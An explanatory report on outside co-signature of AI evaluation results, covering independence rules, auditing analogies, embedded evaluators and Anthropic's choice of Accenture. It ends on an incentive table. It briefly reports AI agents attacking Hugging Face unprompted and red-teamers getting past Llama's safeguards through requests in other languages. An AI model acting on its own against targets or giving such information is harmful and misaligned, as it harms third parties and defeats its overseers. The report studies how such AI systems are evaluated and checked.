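# Third-party co-signature of AI evaluation results: independence, access and accountability

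## What an outside signature on an AI evaluation is for

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which researchers give an AI system questions or tasks, record what it does, and score the record. Some evaluations measure capability, such as how well a model can break into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and a few examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, describes how developers test, fix and retest a model before releasing it. If the model proves good at hacking, its developer may train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public, and if it misbehaves, the developer may postpone the release.

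The developer of an AI model usually runs the evaluations itself and publishes the results in a document called a system card. In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model solved 38 of 100 hacking exercises, and its own safety policy requires extra safeguards at 40 or more. That score depends on many choices the developer made. It chose which saved version of the model (the checkpoint) to test, wrote the software (the harness) that gives the model its tasks and tools, and decided how much effort to spend on getting the model to show its full ability (elicitation). It also chose the exercises, the number of attempts and the rule for counting an exercise as solved. Readers of the system card see only the 38, though other choices could have produced 34 or 45.

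### Why a developer's own report invites doubt

Developers gain from good results and lose from bad ones. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for a standard way of reporting AI audits, starts from this incentive and adds that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if the developer reports it selectively. Every figure in a system card may be correct, but the card can still mislead if the developer left out a test that went badly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has conceded that in its model cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites that line from Amodei's September essay as proof that a long report can still be incomplete.

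A developer can get a result wrong without meaning to mislead. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers with no obvious reason to exaggerate such problems, says outsiders who repeat a developer's tests tend to find errors in the original implementation, surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, and scoring biases that the first team had not recognised. Settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, can also shift results.

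Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it is not enough for developers to publish more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing. But their point about confidentiality is hard to dispute, since a developer can hardly publish the full text of a test on biological weapons.

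The Forum insists that outside assessment complements internal work rather than replacing it, because internal teams know their systems best. That is probably true, but while this knowledge helps a team find faults, it doesn't assure outsiders that the team will disclose them.

### First, second and third parties

Testing and certification bodies in other industries classify checks by who makes them. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own model. In a second-party check, a customer examines the model, as when a hospital tests a diagnostic model on old scans before buying it. In a third-party check, the model is examined by an organisation that neither built it nor buys or uses it, and has no stake in the result.

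A hospital has every reason to examine an AI system closely, but it looks for the faults that matter to a hospital and has no obligation to share its findings. General readers of a system card need someone to examine the system on their behalf and tell them the results.

### What a co-signature is

A co-signature is a public statement in which an outside party puts its name to a specific evaluation result and says how it checked that result. This is a working term, which no law or technical standard appears to define. Organisations that make these statements call themselves evaluators, assessors, auditors or verifiers, and "signer" here means any of them.

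The signed result has to be specific because nobody can check a vague claim. An outside party can check "38 of 100 on this set of exercises" but not "this model is safe". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" runs ahead of the science, since companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A signature on a single stated result largely avoids her objection, but it covers much less.

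The signer also has to say what it did, because its name alone tells the reader little. AI evaluation has no common standards. Evaluators told NPR that there are no set rules for how they work with companies or what their reports must include, so a signature might rest on anything from an afternoon's reading to a month of testing. Financial auditing does have common standards. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes, and goes on to dispute, the traditional view that the audit firm's identity is irrelevant because every examination must conform to the same generally accepted standards.

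### Four depths of checking

At the shallowest depth, the signer read the developer's report, perhaps with confidential annexes, and judged whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. In the invented case, the signer could object that hacking puzzles are a poor guide to attacks on real networks, or that 38 is too close to 40, but it could not tell whether the model really solved 38.

At the next level down, the signer re-analysed the logs. The developer handed over the record of each attempt, including the model's commands and the scorer's verdict, and the signer recounted the results. Suppose the signer finds that the scoring program rejected five correct answers because of a stray space. The true figure is then 43, and the safeguards are required. But the logs cover only the runs that the developer made and chose to share, so a recount can't show what the model would have scored if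 the developer had made more effort to draw out its ability.

A deeper check is to re-run the test, which auditors call re-performance. This can expose a faulty set-up that looked fine on paper. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors seldom repeat a whole suite and more commonly pick out results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. A score of 38 against a limit of 40 would qualify. The signer needs a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and the Forum says both are often hard to get. A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and with 100 exercises chance alone can move the score by several points, so a score of 41 on the second run would not by itself prove the first one wrong.

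At the greatest depth, the signer designed and ran its own test. If the developer's exercises are all single puzzles, for example, the signer might build a set that requires a long attack with many steps. This catches design flaws that re-running the developer's test would not reveal, because a badly designed test gives the same wrong answer each time. But if the signer's test comes out at 52 and the developer's came out at 38, readers have to work out whether the developer's result was mistaken or the two tests measure different things.

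In notes on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. He counts the dangerous-capability tests of the nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as generating facts, and METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as analysing evidence. He suspects that the two tasks require quite different skills and doubts that one organisation should always do both.

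The four depths are ordered by how much the signer did itself, but a deeper check does not automatically include the shallower ones. A signer who re-runs 100 exercises without asking what they measure may miss an objection that a careful reader of the report would quickly raise. Conversely, the Forum notes that a review of methods cannot catch implementation errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

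Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, with four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of whole companies. The levels rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice. The top two are not yet technically feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A high rating on one scale does not guarantee a high rating on the other, because a signer could re-run a test in full and still rely on the developer's assurance that the model it received is the one customers will use.

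### Three purposes of an outside assessment

Why would a developer bring in an outsider at all? The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes.

Confirmation means checking whether the developer's results are reproducible, whether its tests measure what they are meant to measure, and whether its conclusions follow. It includes re-running tests, reviewing methods, and what the Forum calls holistic review. In a holistic review, the assessor traces the whole argument from test results to a safety conclusion and looks for weak inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that this kind of review is limited because it relies on documents that describe the system as its designers intended it, and the system in operation may differ.

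An assessor checks robustness by seeing whether a safety conclusion holds under a different method. It runs its own tests, or attacks the model's safeguards as a malicious user would.

Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or capacity it lacks, for example by building a specialised biology test or adding staff in a busy period. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims.

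The first three depths of signature serve confirmation, and the fourth serves robustness. Supplementation fits badly with a co-signature, because an outsider who built the biology test for the developer helped produce the result and would be vouching for their own work by signing it. The developer may be better informed for the help, but the reader still lacks an independent check.

Sources differ somewhat on how far confirmation can go. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with robustness work added as they come closer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, not just validate approaches the company selected. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and its scheme leaves much to their discretion. Yet for a modest claim about a less capable model, a check of the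 developer's own test may be all that readers need, and it costs far less.

### Discovering a fault and reporting it

Whatever the depth, a signature can fail in two ways. The signer may miss the fault, or it may find the fault and sign anyway. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo built both failures into a definition of audit quality in 1981. As Simunic and Stein quote her, quality is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out for an AI evaluation:

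quality of the signature = P(the signer discovers a fault, if there is one) × P(the signer reports it, once discovered)

A signer's chance of finding a fault depends on access and skill. A signer who sees only a summary table will miss most of what could be wrong, as will one who sees everything but understands little of it. The chance that the signer reports a fault once it is found depends on independence and accountability. A signer who hopes for another contract has a reason to let a fault pass, while one who would suffer if the fault came to light later has a reason to report it. These two chances multiply, so a high chance of one cannot make up for a very low chance of the other.

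The phrase "market assessed" also makes quality depend on what users believe about the auditor, so a careful but unknown signer gets little credit at first.

DeAngelo also concluded that larger audit firms deliver higher quality because they have more clients to lose if they are caught cheating. Simunic and Stein found several links in this argument "very vague", especially the one between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of discovering anything. They are right, since fear of disgrace may make a signer honest about what it found without helping it find more. The empirical tests they surveyed of whether the biggest firms gave better audits were suggestive but inconclusive. The definition does not depend on the claim about size.

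Simunic and Stein also describe how an auditor's name on a set of accounts leads users to revise, as in Bayes' theorem, their prior belief that the accounts contain a material error. The same reasoning works for evaluation results, and it is easiest to follow with whole numbers.

Suppose a reader thinks that a certain kind of result has a 20% chance of being wrong, so that of 1,000 such results, 200 are wrong and 800 are right. The signer signs every correct result and refuses to sign a wrong one only if it discovers the fault and is willing to report it. If it has a 60% chance of discovering a fault and a 50% chance of reporting one it has discovered, it discovers 120 of the 200 faults and reports 60. It signs the other 140 wrong results along with the 800 right ones. Of the 940 signed results, 140 are wrong, so a signature lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that a result is wrong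 from 20% to about 15%.

If discovery rises to 0.9 and reporting to 0.95, the signer discovers 180 faults and reports 171, so only 29 wrong results are signed. They make up about 3.5% of the 829 signed results.

In general, if *p* is the reader's initial doubt and *q* is the product of the two chances, the doubt that remains after a signature is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). With *p* at 20%, the formula gives:

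| Chance of discovery | Chance of reporting | Doubt left after a signature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 14.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.5% |

The signer in the third row finds every fault but reports only half of them, which still leaves the reader with more than half of the original doubt. Giving this signer better access would not reduce that doubt.

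These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI evaluators. It is also generous to assume that a signer never refuses a sound result. If the weaker signer turned away one sound result in ten, the doubt after its signature would be about 16% instead of 15%. The results also depend heavily on how much the reader doubts the evaluation to begin with. A reader who starts at 50% doubt would still have about 41% after the weaker signer's signature, and about 13% after the stronger one's. Simunic and Stein make a similar observation about companies, which want different degrees of credibility in an auditor partly because the users of their accounts start with different levels of suspicion. A strong signer is more useful to a developer whom readers hardly trust than to a developer with a long clean record, and a weak signer is less useful.

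### Why demand rose in 2026

Cotra connects the sudden interest in outside evaluators with a run of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved and with signs that AI progress was speeding up. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face unprompted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and on 12 September he committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". An embedded evaluator is a signer whose staff work inside the developer over a period and can check its practices as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 18 September Anthropic's *Partnering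 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, with each side expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The same day, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. At the end of the month, six companies, including Google and Meta, endorsed outside auditors or evaluators in a voluntary White House accord. By 15 October six METR employees had office space and internal access at Anthropic, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. Anthropic acknowledged in its September announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

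## Testing whether the signer is independent

A signer's ties to the developer largely determine whether it reports the faults it finds, and readers have to judge those ties from outside.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. A signer is independent in fact if its ties do not influence its judgement. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about those ties would still trust its judgement. A signer can have one without the other. For example, an evaluator whose brother works for the developer may still be honest, while one with no visible ties may be influenced by a private hope of getting a job there.

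Readers can't inspect a signer's motives, so how much they trust a signature depends in practice on how independent the signer appears. In the earlier example, the stronger signer cut a reader's doubt from 20% to about 3.5%. If that signer's ties lead the reader to assume it reports only half of what it finds, the reader's doubt falls only to about 12%, however honest the signer is.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test from the evaluator METR's policy for its own staff. Staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this account would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but the people applying it have an interest in passing it. They may also find it hard to imagine how their ties look to someone who doesn't work in AI safety.

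### Seven ties to check

The first test is whether the developer has any ownership of the signer or control over it. The developer may own part of the signer, hold a seat on its board or have a say in who runs it. The developer can also have control without owning shares, for example if the signer could not survive without a loan from the developer.

The next thing to check is whether the signer's staff hold shares in the developer. A tester might have once worked for the developer and left with stock. If that tester's recount changes the 38 to a 43, the developer has to add safeguards and perhaps delay its release, and the tester may lose money. The shareholdings that matter most are those of the people who did the evaluation and anyone who could overrule them.

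Other business with the developer includes consulting, reselling its models and building products with it. The fee for the evaluation itself raises separate questions. A signer might charge $200,000 for its evaluation and earn $20 million a year from helping customers install the developer's software. The signer would know that a bad report could cost it that income, even if nobody at the developer made a threat.

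Past and pending employment can affect a signer's independence in different ways. A former employee of the AI company may have to judge old friends, or work they helped produce. Someone negotiating for a job there has a more direct reason to please the company. Banning all former employees would make signers more likely to report the faults they find, but they might find fewer, because people who have worked inside an AI company often know best where to look.

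A tester can also have any of these interests through family or close colleagues. A tester who owns no shares may be married to someone who does, or may have a sister who runs the team under evaluation.

Donors matter because many evaluators are nonprofits that rely on donations. A nonprofit can refuse all money from AI companies and still depend on a donor whose fortune is partly invested in one of them. Even if the donor never interferes, readers may wonder whether the nonprofit would publish a finding the donor would dislike.

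Ties to the developer's competitors can bias a signer against the developer. A signer partly owned by a competitor gains if the developer looks bad, so it may refuse to sign a sound result. A reader who checks only for ties to the developer will miss this conflict of interest.

A signer that finds a tie can disclose it, take the person concerned off the work or decline the job. Disclosure is the easiest option, but it leaves the bias in place, and readers have to guess how large it is.

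### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of third-party evaluators, with twelve member organisations by Bak-Coleman's count. The nonprofit research group Transluce founded and chairs it. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. It combines a standard with a checklist for evaluators.

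Section 2.2 requires an evaluator that claims to meet the standard to be able to state that the "system provider" (the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over it. This condition is firm, but it covers only control. A developer that owned a tenth of the evaluator, or supplied a third of its income, could have considerable influence over it without controlling it in the ordinary sense.

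Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and then lists more specific items. Item 3 covers equity stakes, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

An evaluator under the developer's control therefore fails section 2.2 even if it discloses the control, but an evaluator with a conflict under section 2.4 appears to meet the standard as long as it discloses the conflict. Readers then have to decide how much the conflict matters.

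Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1. METR completed its checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. The standard sets minimum requirements, as its title indicates, so evaluators can add to them. SecureBio, which assesses what AI models can do in biology, says it follows the standard and adds practices of its own, such as keeping a private set of test tasks.

### What the September letter adds

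*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 18 September 2026, sets five conditions for embedded evaluators, the first of which concerns independence. An organisation that embeds evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept any reward that depends on what it finds. It should also disclose and mitigate potential conflicts.

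The letter's restriction on other business goes well beyond a duty to disclose. Under section 2.4 of AEF-1, an evaluator with a large consulting contract could disclose it and continue evaluating, whereas the letter's signatories would rule that evaluator out. The wording also covers competitors of the company under evaluation, since it refers to frontier AI companies in general. On a plain reading, an organisation that OpenAI owned could not embed evaluators at Anthropic.

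But the signatories did not define "significant". They also set no specific rule for former employees, relatives or donors, so those ties fall under the general duty to disclose and mitigate.

Two other conditions help with independence indirectly. The signatories want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. If one holds back because of a tie nobody knows about, another without that tie may still speak up. The signatories also want evaluators to have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report. The remaining conditions concern publication and access.

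The signatories have an interest in a rule against other commercial business, which would exclude many consulting firms and leave more of the work to organisations like theirs. They signed in a personal capacity, but they include the heads of Transluce, the AI safety group FAR.AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, as well as a member of METR's policy staff. Their interest doesn't make the rule bad, and financial auditors have worked under a stricter version for more than twenty years.

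### How financial auditors' rules compare

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for firms that audit public companies.

The Act bans an auditor from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including keeping its books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets, taking over its internal audit and acting as its manager. In several of these cases the auditor would be auditing its own work, much like an evaluator that helped build a test and then vouched for its result.

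The Act also requires partner rotation. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars them from that client's audit for another five. Rotation prevents a partner from growing too close to the client and ensures that someone new eventually looks at the old decisions. The Forum's letter has no equivalent, although embedded evaluators seem especially likely to need one because they may share an office with the developer's staff for years. The drawback is that rotation loses knowledge, which would hurt more in a field with few specialists.

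Audit firms must also observe a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. SEC rules also bar a client's former employees from working on the audit of any period in which they worked there. The professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires auditors who are considering a job with a client to report it and leave the audit until they have turned the offer down or stopped seeking the job.

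The table compares the three sets of rules for each tie. "Disclose" means that only a general duty to disclose clearly applies.

| Tie | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter | US auditors' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | No control by the developer; disclose equity stakes | No ownership or governance by any frontier AI company | Client may not invest in the auditor |
| Shares held by staff | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate | No shares in the client for audit staff, their spouses or dependants |
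| Other business | Disclose | None that is "significant" | Listed services and joint business banned |
| Employment | Disclose current jobs | Disclose and mitigate | Cooling-off period; withdrawal during job talks |
| Family | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate | Close relatives may not hold key financial posts at the client |
| Donors' stakes | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate | No real counterpart |
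| Competitors | Disclose equity stakes and current jobs | Same limits as for the developer | No general ban |

US rules on auditor independence are mostly fixed prohibitions, and disclosing a banned tie does not make it acceptable. AI evaluators mostly rely on disclosure instead. The auditor rules also don't cover some ties that matter in AI evaluation. They leave out donors, because partners own the audit firms, and ties to a client's competitors, because the large firms routinely audit companies that compete with each other.

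### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's first post, of 28 November 2026, was about who funds and staffs the Forum's members. He writes that people involved in the project then contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), his reply of 3 December, criticises the standard itself. It opens with a fable about Andy, who founded an AI company with his sister. He gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father also invests in the company. During the evaluation, Andy's sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he gives the company a favourable report. Bak-Coleman maintains that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

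His case is strongest on employment. Item 5 of section 2.4 includes the word "simultaneously", so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who starts work there next month, can truthfully answer no. Other fields also count past interests. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

Bak-Coleman describes three evaluators who had ties to the companies they evaluated. One worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic while in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another had left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist omitted his old job. The third consulted for OpenAI, was listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

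These examples don't show that anyone skewed a result. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is a link to the disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have told readers more than the employment question required. The general wording of section 2.4 arguably required this disclosure, since job talks are plainly a potential conflict. But an evaluator who wanted to hide such talks could fill in that part of the checklist without making a false statement. Under the accountants' code, the evaluator would have had to leave the work even after disclosing the talks. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would fix most of this problem.

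Bak-Coleman also reads the clause on competitors accurately. Section 2.2 rules out control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't mention control by its competitors. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The letter might not rule out the assessment either, since a small investor doesn't own or govern a company. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

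Whether family ties are covered depends on whether one reads the checklist or the standard. A sister who holds shares her brother gave her is an obvious potential conflict, which an honest evaluator would disclose under the general clause, though a careless one might not think of it unless asked about siblings. US audit rules count parents, siblings and adult children as close family for some purposes, so the Forum could borrow a definition. Friends and former colleagues, whom Bak-Coleman also wants covered, are harder to define. In a field this small, a rule covering every former colleague would make disclosures so long that few people would read them.

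Disclosure does little about an evaluator's fear of losing future access. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Where evaluation is voluntary, a developer can decline to invite a critical evaluator back. Nearly every evaluator has this worry, so a line about it on each checklist wouldn't help readers judge a particular evaluator. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 can't solve this, but probably no form that an evaluator fills in could. The letter's condition on retaliation comes closer, if it covers a refusal to invite the evaluator back. Financial auditors have a further protection. When a US public company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change and describe any recent disagreement with the auditor over the accounts. A developer could promise to do the same when it drops an evaluator.

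The broadest criticism concerns donors. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluation organisations, and staff move among all three. He writes that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to the causes its members think do the most good, including preventing catastrophes from AI. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures".

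AFP reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR's statement rules out the most direct kind of payment but doesn't cover investors, who are the subject of the complaint. Bak-Coleman expects another reply, that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

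His map is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove influence. He built it with extensive help from AI, describes it as far from exhaustive and asks readers to report errors. The comparison with oil companies is also imperfect, because a donor who holds AI shares but gives money out of fear of AI might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Readers could therefore suspect an evaluator with such donors of being too soft or too hard on a developer, and they can't judge either suspicion without knowing who the donors are and what they own. An evaluator could publish a list of its large donors and ask each to declare any stake in an AI company.

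If readers rejected every nonprofit with such donors, few experienced evaluators would be left. An organisation without donors usually gets its income from clients, which brings back the problem of other business.

### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator under its September commitment is Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says Faculty will test and red-team models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), examine whether they follow human intentions, and test their safeguards.

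Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. On 9 December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an "Accenture Anthropic Business Group" and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its model Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also get Anthropic's coding tool. The companies planned a joint product to help businesses adopt AI across their software teams, other products for banks, hospitals and governments, and a centre inside Accenture, in which both would invest, for designing new products. Szkutak (2025), in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, reported that the partnership runs for three years and that the companies had not disclosed its financial terms. The partnership should therefore still be in force for the first two years of the evaluation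 work.

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic has kept growing since an earlier collaboration with Amazon's cloud business, in which Accenture and Anthropic planned to train more than 1,400 engineers on Anthropic's models. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform launched with Anthropic, and offers customers a "ready-made bench of Claude experts". If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, its parent company, Accenture, would have to explain the flaw to customers who had bought Claude on Accenture's advice.

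Accenture meets the ownership requirement in the letter's first condition, since Anthropic neither owns nor governs it. Direct payment by Anthropic doesn't break the condition on rewards either, unless the amount depends on the findings. But on any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the condition on "other significant commercial business", because its work with Anthropic includes a dedicated business group, joint products and joint investment. In its defence, the 30,000 trainees are only about 4% of Accenture's more than 700,000 employees, and outsiders can't tell how much revenue is at stake without the financial terms. The letter appeared on the same day as Anthropic's announcement and doesn't mention Accenture.

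The result would probably be different under AEF-1. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic doesn't put it under Anthropic's control, so section 2.2 doesn't seem to rule it out. Section 2.4 would require Accenture to disclose the partnership, which it could do in a paragraph because the partnership is already public.

US audit rules would prohibit the arrangement, since an auditor may not have a direct business relationship with its client beyond ordinary purchases and professional services. In a closely similar case in 2004, an SEC administrative judge barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking on new public audit clients for six months. While auditing the software company PeopleSoft, the firm had developed and sold a product jointly with PeopleSoft and had helped other customers install PeopleSoft's software. No comparable rule binds an AI evaluator, and Accenture has broken no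 law by taking the work. But the case suggests that a regulator with long experience of such partnerships would object to this one.

Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial work, which is helping businesses and governments use AI, as a qualification. It expects Accenture's knowledge of how they use AI to inform the testing. This argument has some merit, because a firm that has installed AI in hundreds of companies may think of failures that a research group would not. The quality of a signature depends on the chance of discovering a problem and the chance of reporting it. Anthropic is arguing that the commercial tie raises the chance of discovery, while the letter's signatories worry about the chance of reporting. A gain in discovery makes up for a loss in reporting only if it is proportionately at least as large.

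Anthropic also treats the arrangement as a start. AFP reports that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but wants pooled or government funding in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that idea to Anthropic's June policy framework and says the company was in talks with nonprofits, including METR, about pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves. METR's staff had arrived by mid-October, so an evaluator without Accenture's business ties can check some of what Accenture checks, as the letter's signatories wanted.

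The deal is also not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That would make Accenture less dependent on one evaluation client, but it also ties Accenture to Anthropic's competitors. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has a reason to keep both companies happy, which might make it even-handed between them but might also make it reluctant to publish anything that would put customers off AI in general.

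Accenture could make Faculty more independent by separating it from the Claude business. Faculty's evaluators would report to managers who have no sales targets for Claude, would receive bonuses that don't depend on Accenture's income from Anthropic, and would not move to the business group straight after an evaluation. Accenture could also publish how much it earns from Anthropic, so that readers could compare the figure with the word "significant". Separating Faculty internally would not satisfy the US ban on joint business, which applies to the whole audit firm, but it would be better than disclosure alone.

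### Independence from government

A government body has no commercial ties to the developer, since it has no models to sell and needs no contract. But it may still lack independence because its managers answer to politicians, who may have reasons to hold back a finding even when the developer has no power to do so.

In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a two-day exercise with the group Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Virginia. About 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's language model Llama and a tool for making video avatars. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an investigation by *WIRED*. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked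 in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

NIST never published the finished report. One participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note that adds only that it was January 2025 and that readers could draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The reason remains uncertain because these sources were anonymous and NIST and its parent department declined to comment. Another theory is that the government's attention had moved to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well, so the obstacle may not have been one party's politics. The Decoder also relays a complaint that some categories in NIST's risk framework, which the exercise applied, were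 too vague to be useful, which may have given officials another reason not to publish.

None of the seven ties is needed to explain what happened. The researchers found a great many faults, but the public got no official report of them, so the chance of a fault being reported to readers who relied on official reporting was zero. Meanwhile, people went on using the systems. The Forum's letter would not have helped, because its signatories ask for protection from interference by the companies under evaluation.

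The case also raises a problem for Anthropic's hope that governments will one day pay for embedded evaluators. Public money would make a signer less dependent on the developer, but an official who disliked a finding could cut the signer's budget. A developer that wants a government body's signature should find out whether the evaluators can publish without approval from political appointees, and whether they would keep that right after a change of government.

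## Deciding who chooses and pays the signer

A signer with no shares in the developer, no other business with it and no relatives there may still go easy on it, because the developer usually chooses the signer, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Most outside checking works this way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists company accounts, credit ratings, food safety and timber among the markets that rely on outside auditors. In all of these markets the audited firm hires its own auditor, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the auditor's incentives.

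AI evaluators feel the same pressure. Evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has worked on bills about AI auditors, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### When candour pays

Suppose a signer has recounted the logs and knows that the developer's 38 should be a 43. If it signs the 38 anyway, it keeps the developer happy but risks exposure. If it refuses, it risks losing future work. Candour pays when:

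*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that someone finds out that the signature was false, and *L* is what the signer would then lose in clients, fines and reputation. *V* is the value of future contracts with the developer, and *q* is how much a critical report lowers the signer's chance of getting them. (The letters *p* and *q* had other meanings in the earlier formula for a reader's doubt.)

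The following figures are illustrative. If future contracts are worth $2 million and a critical report lowers the chance of getting them by 40 percentage points, refusing to sign costs the signer $800,000 on average. If a false signature has a 5% chance of coming to light, the signer must stand to lose more than $16 million if caught for honesty to be the better financial choice. The table keeps *V* at $2 million and varies the other values.

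| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Drop in the chance of future work (*q*) | Loss above which candour pays (*L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | $16m |
| 20% | 0.4 | $4m |
| 5% | 0.1 | $4m |
| 5% | 0.01 | $0.4m |

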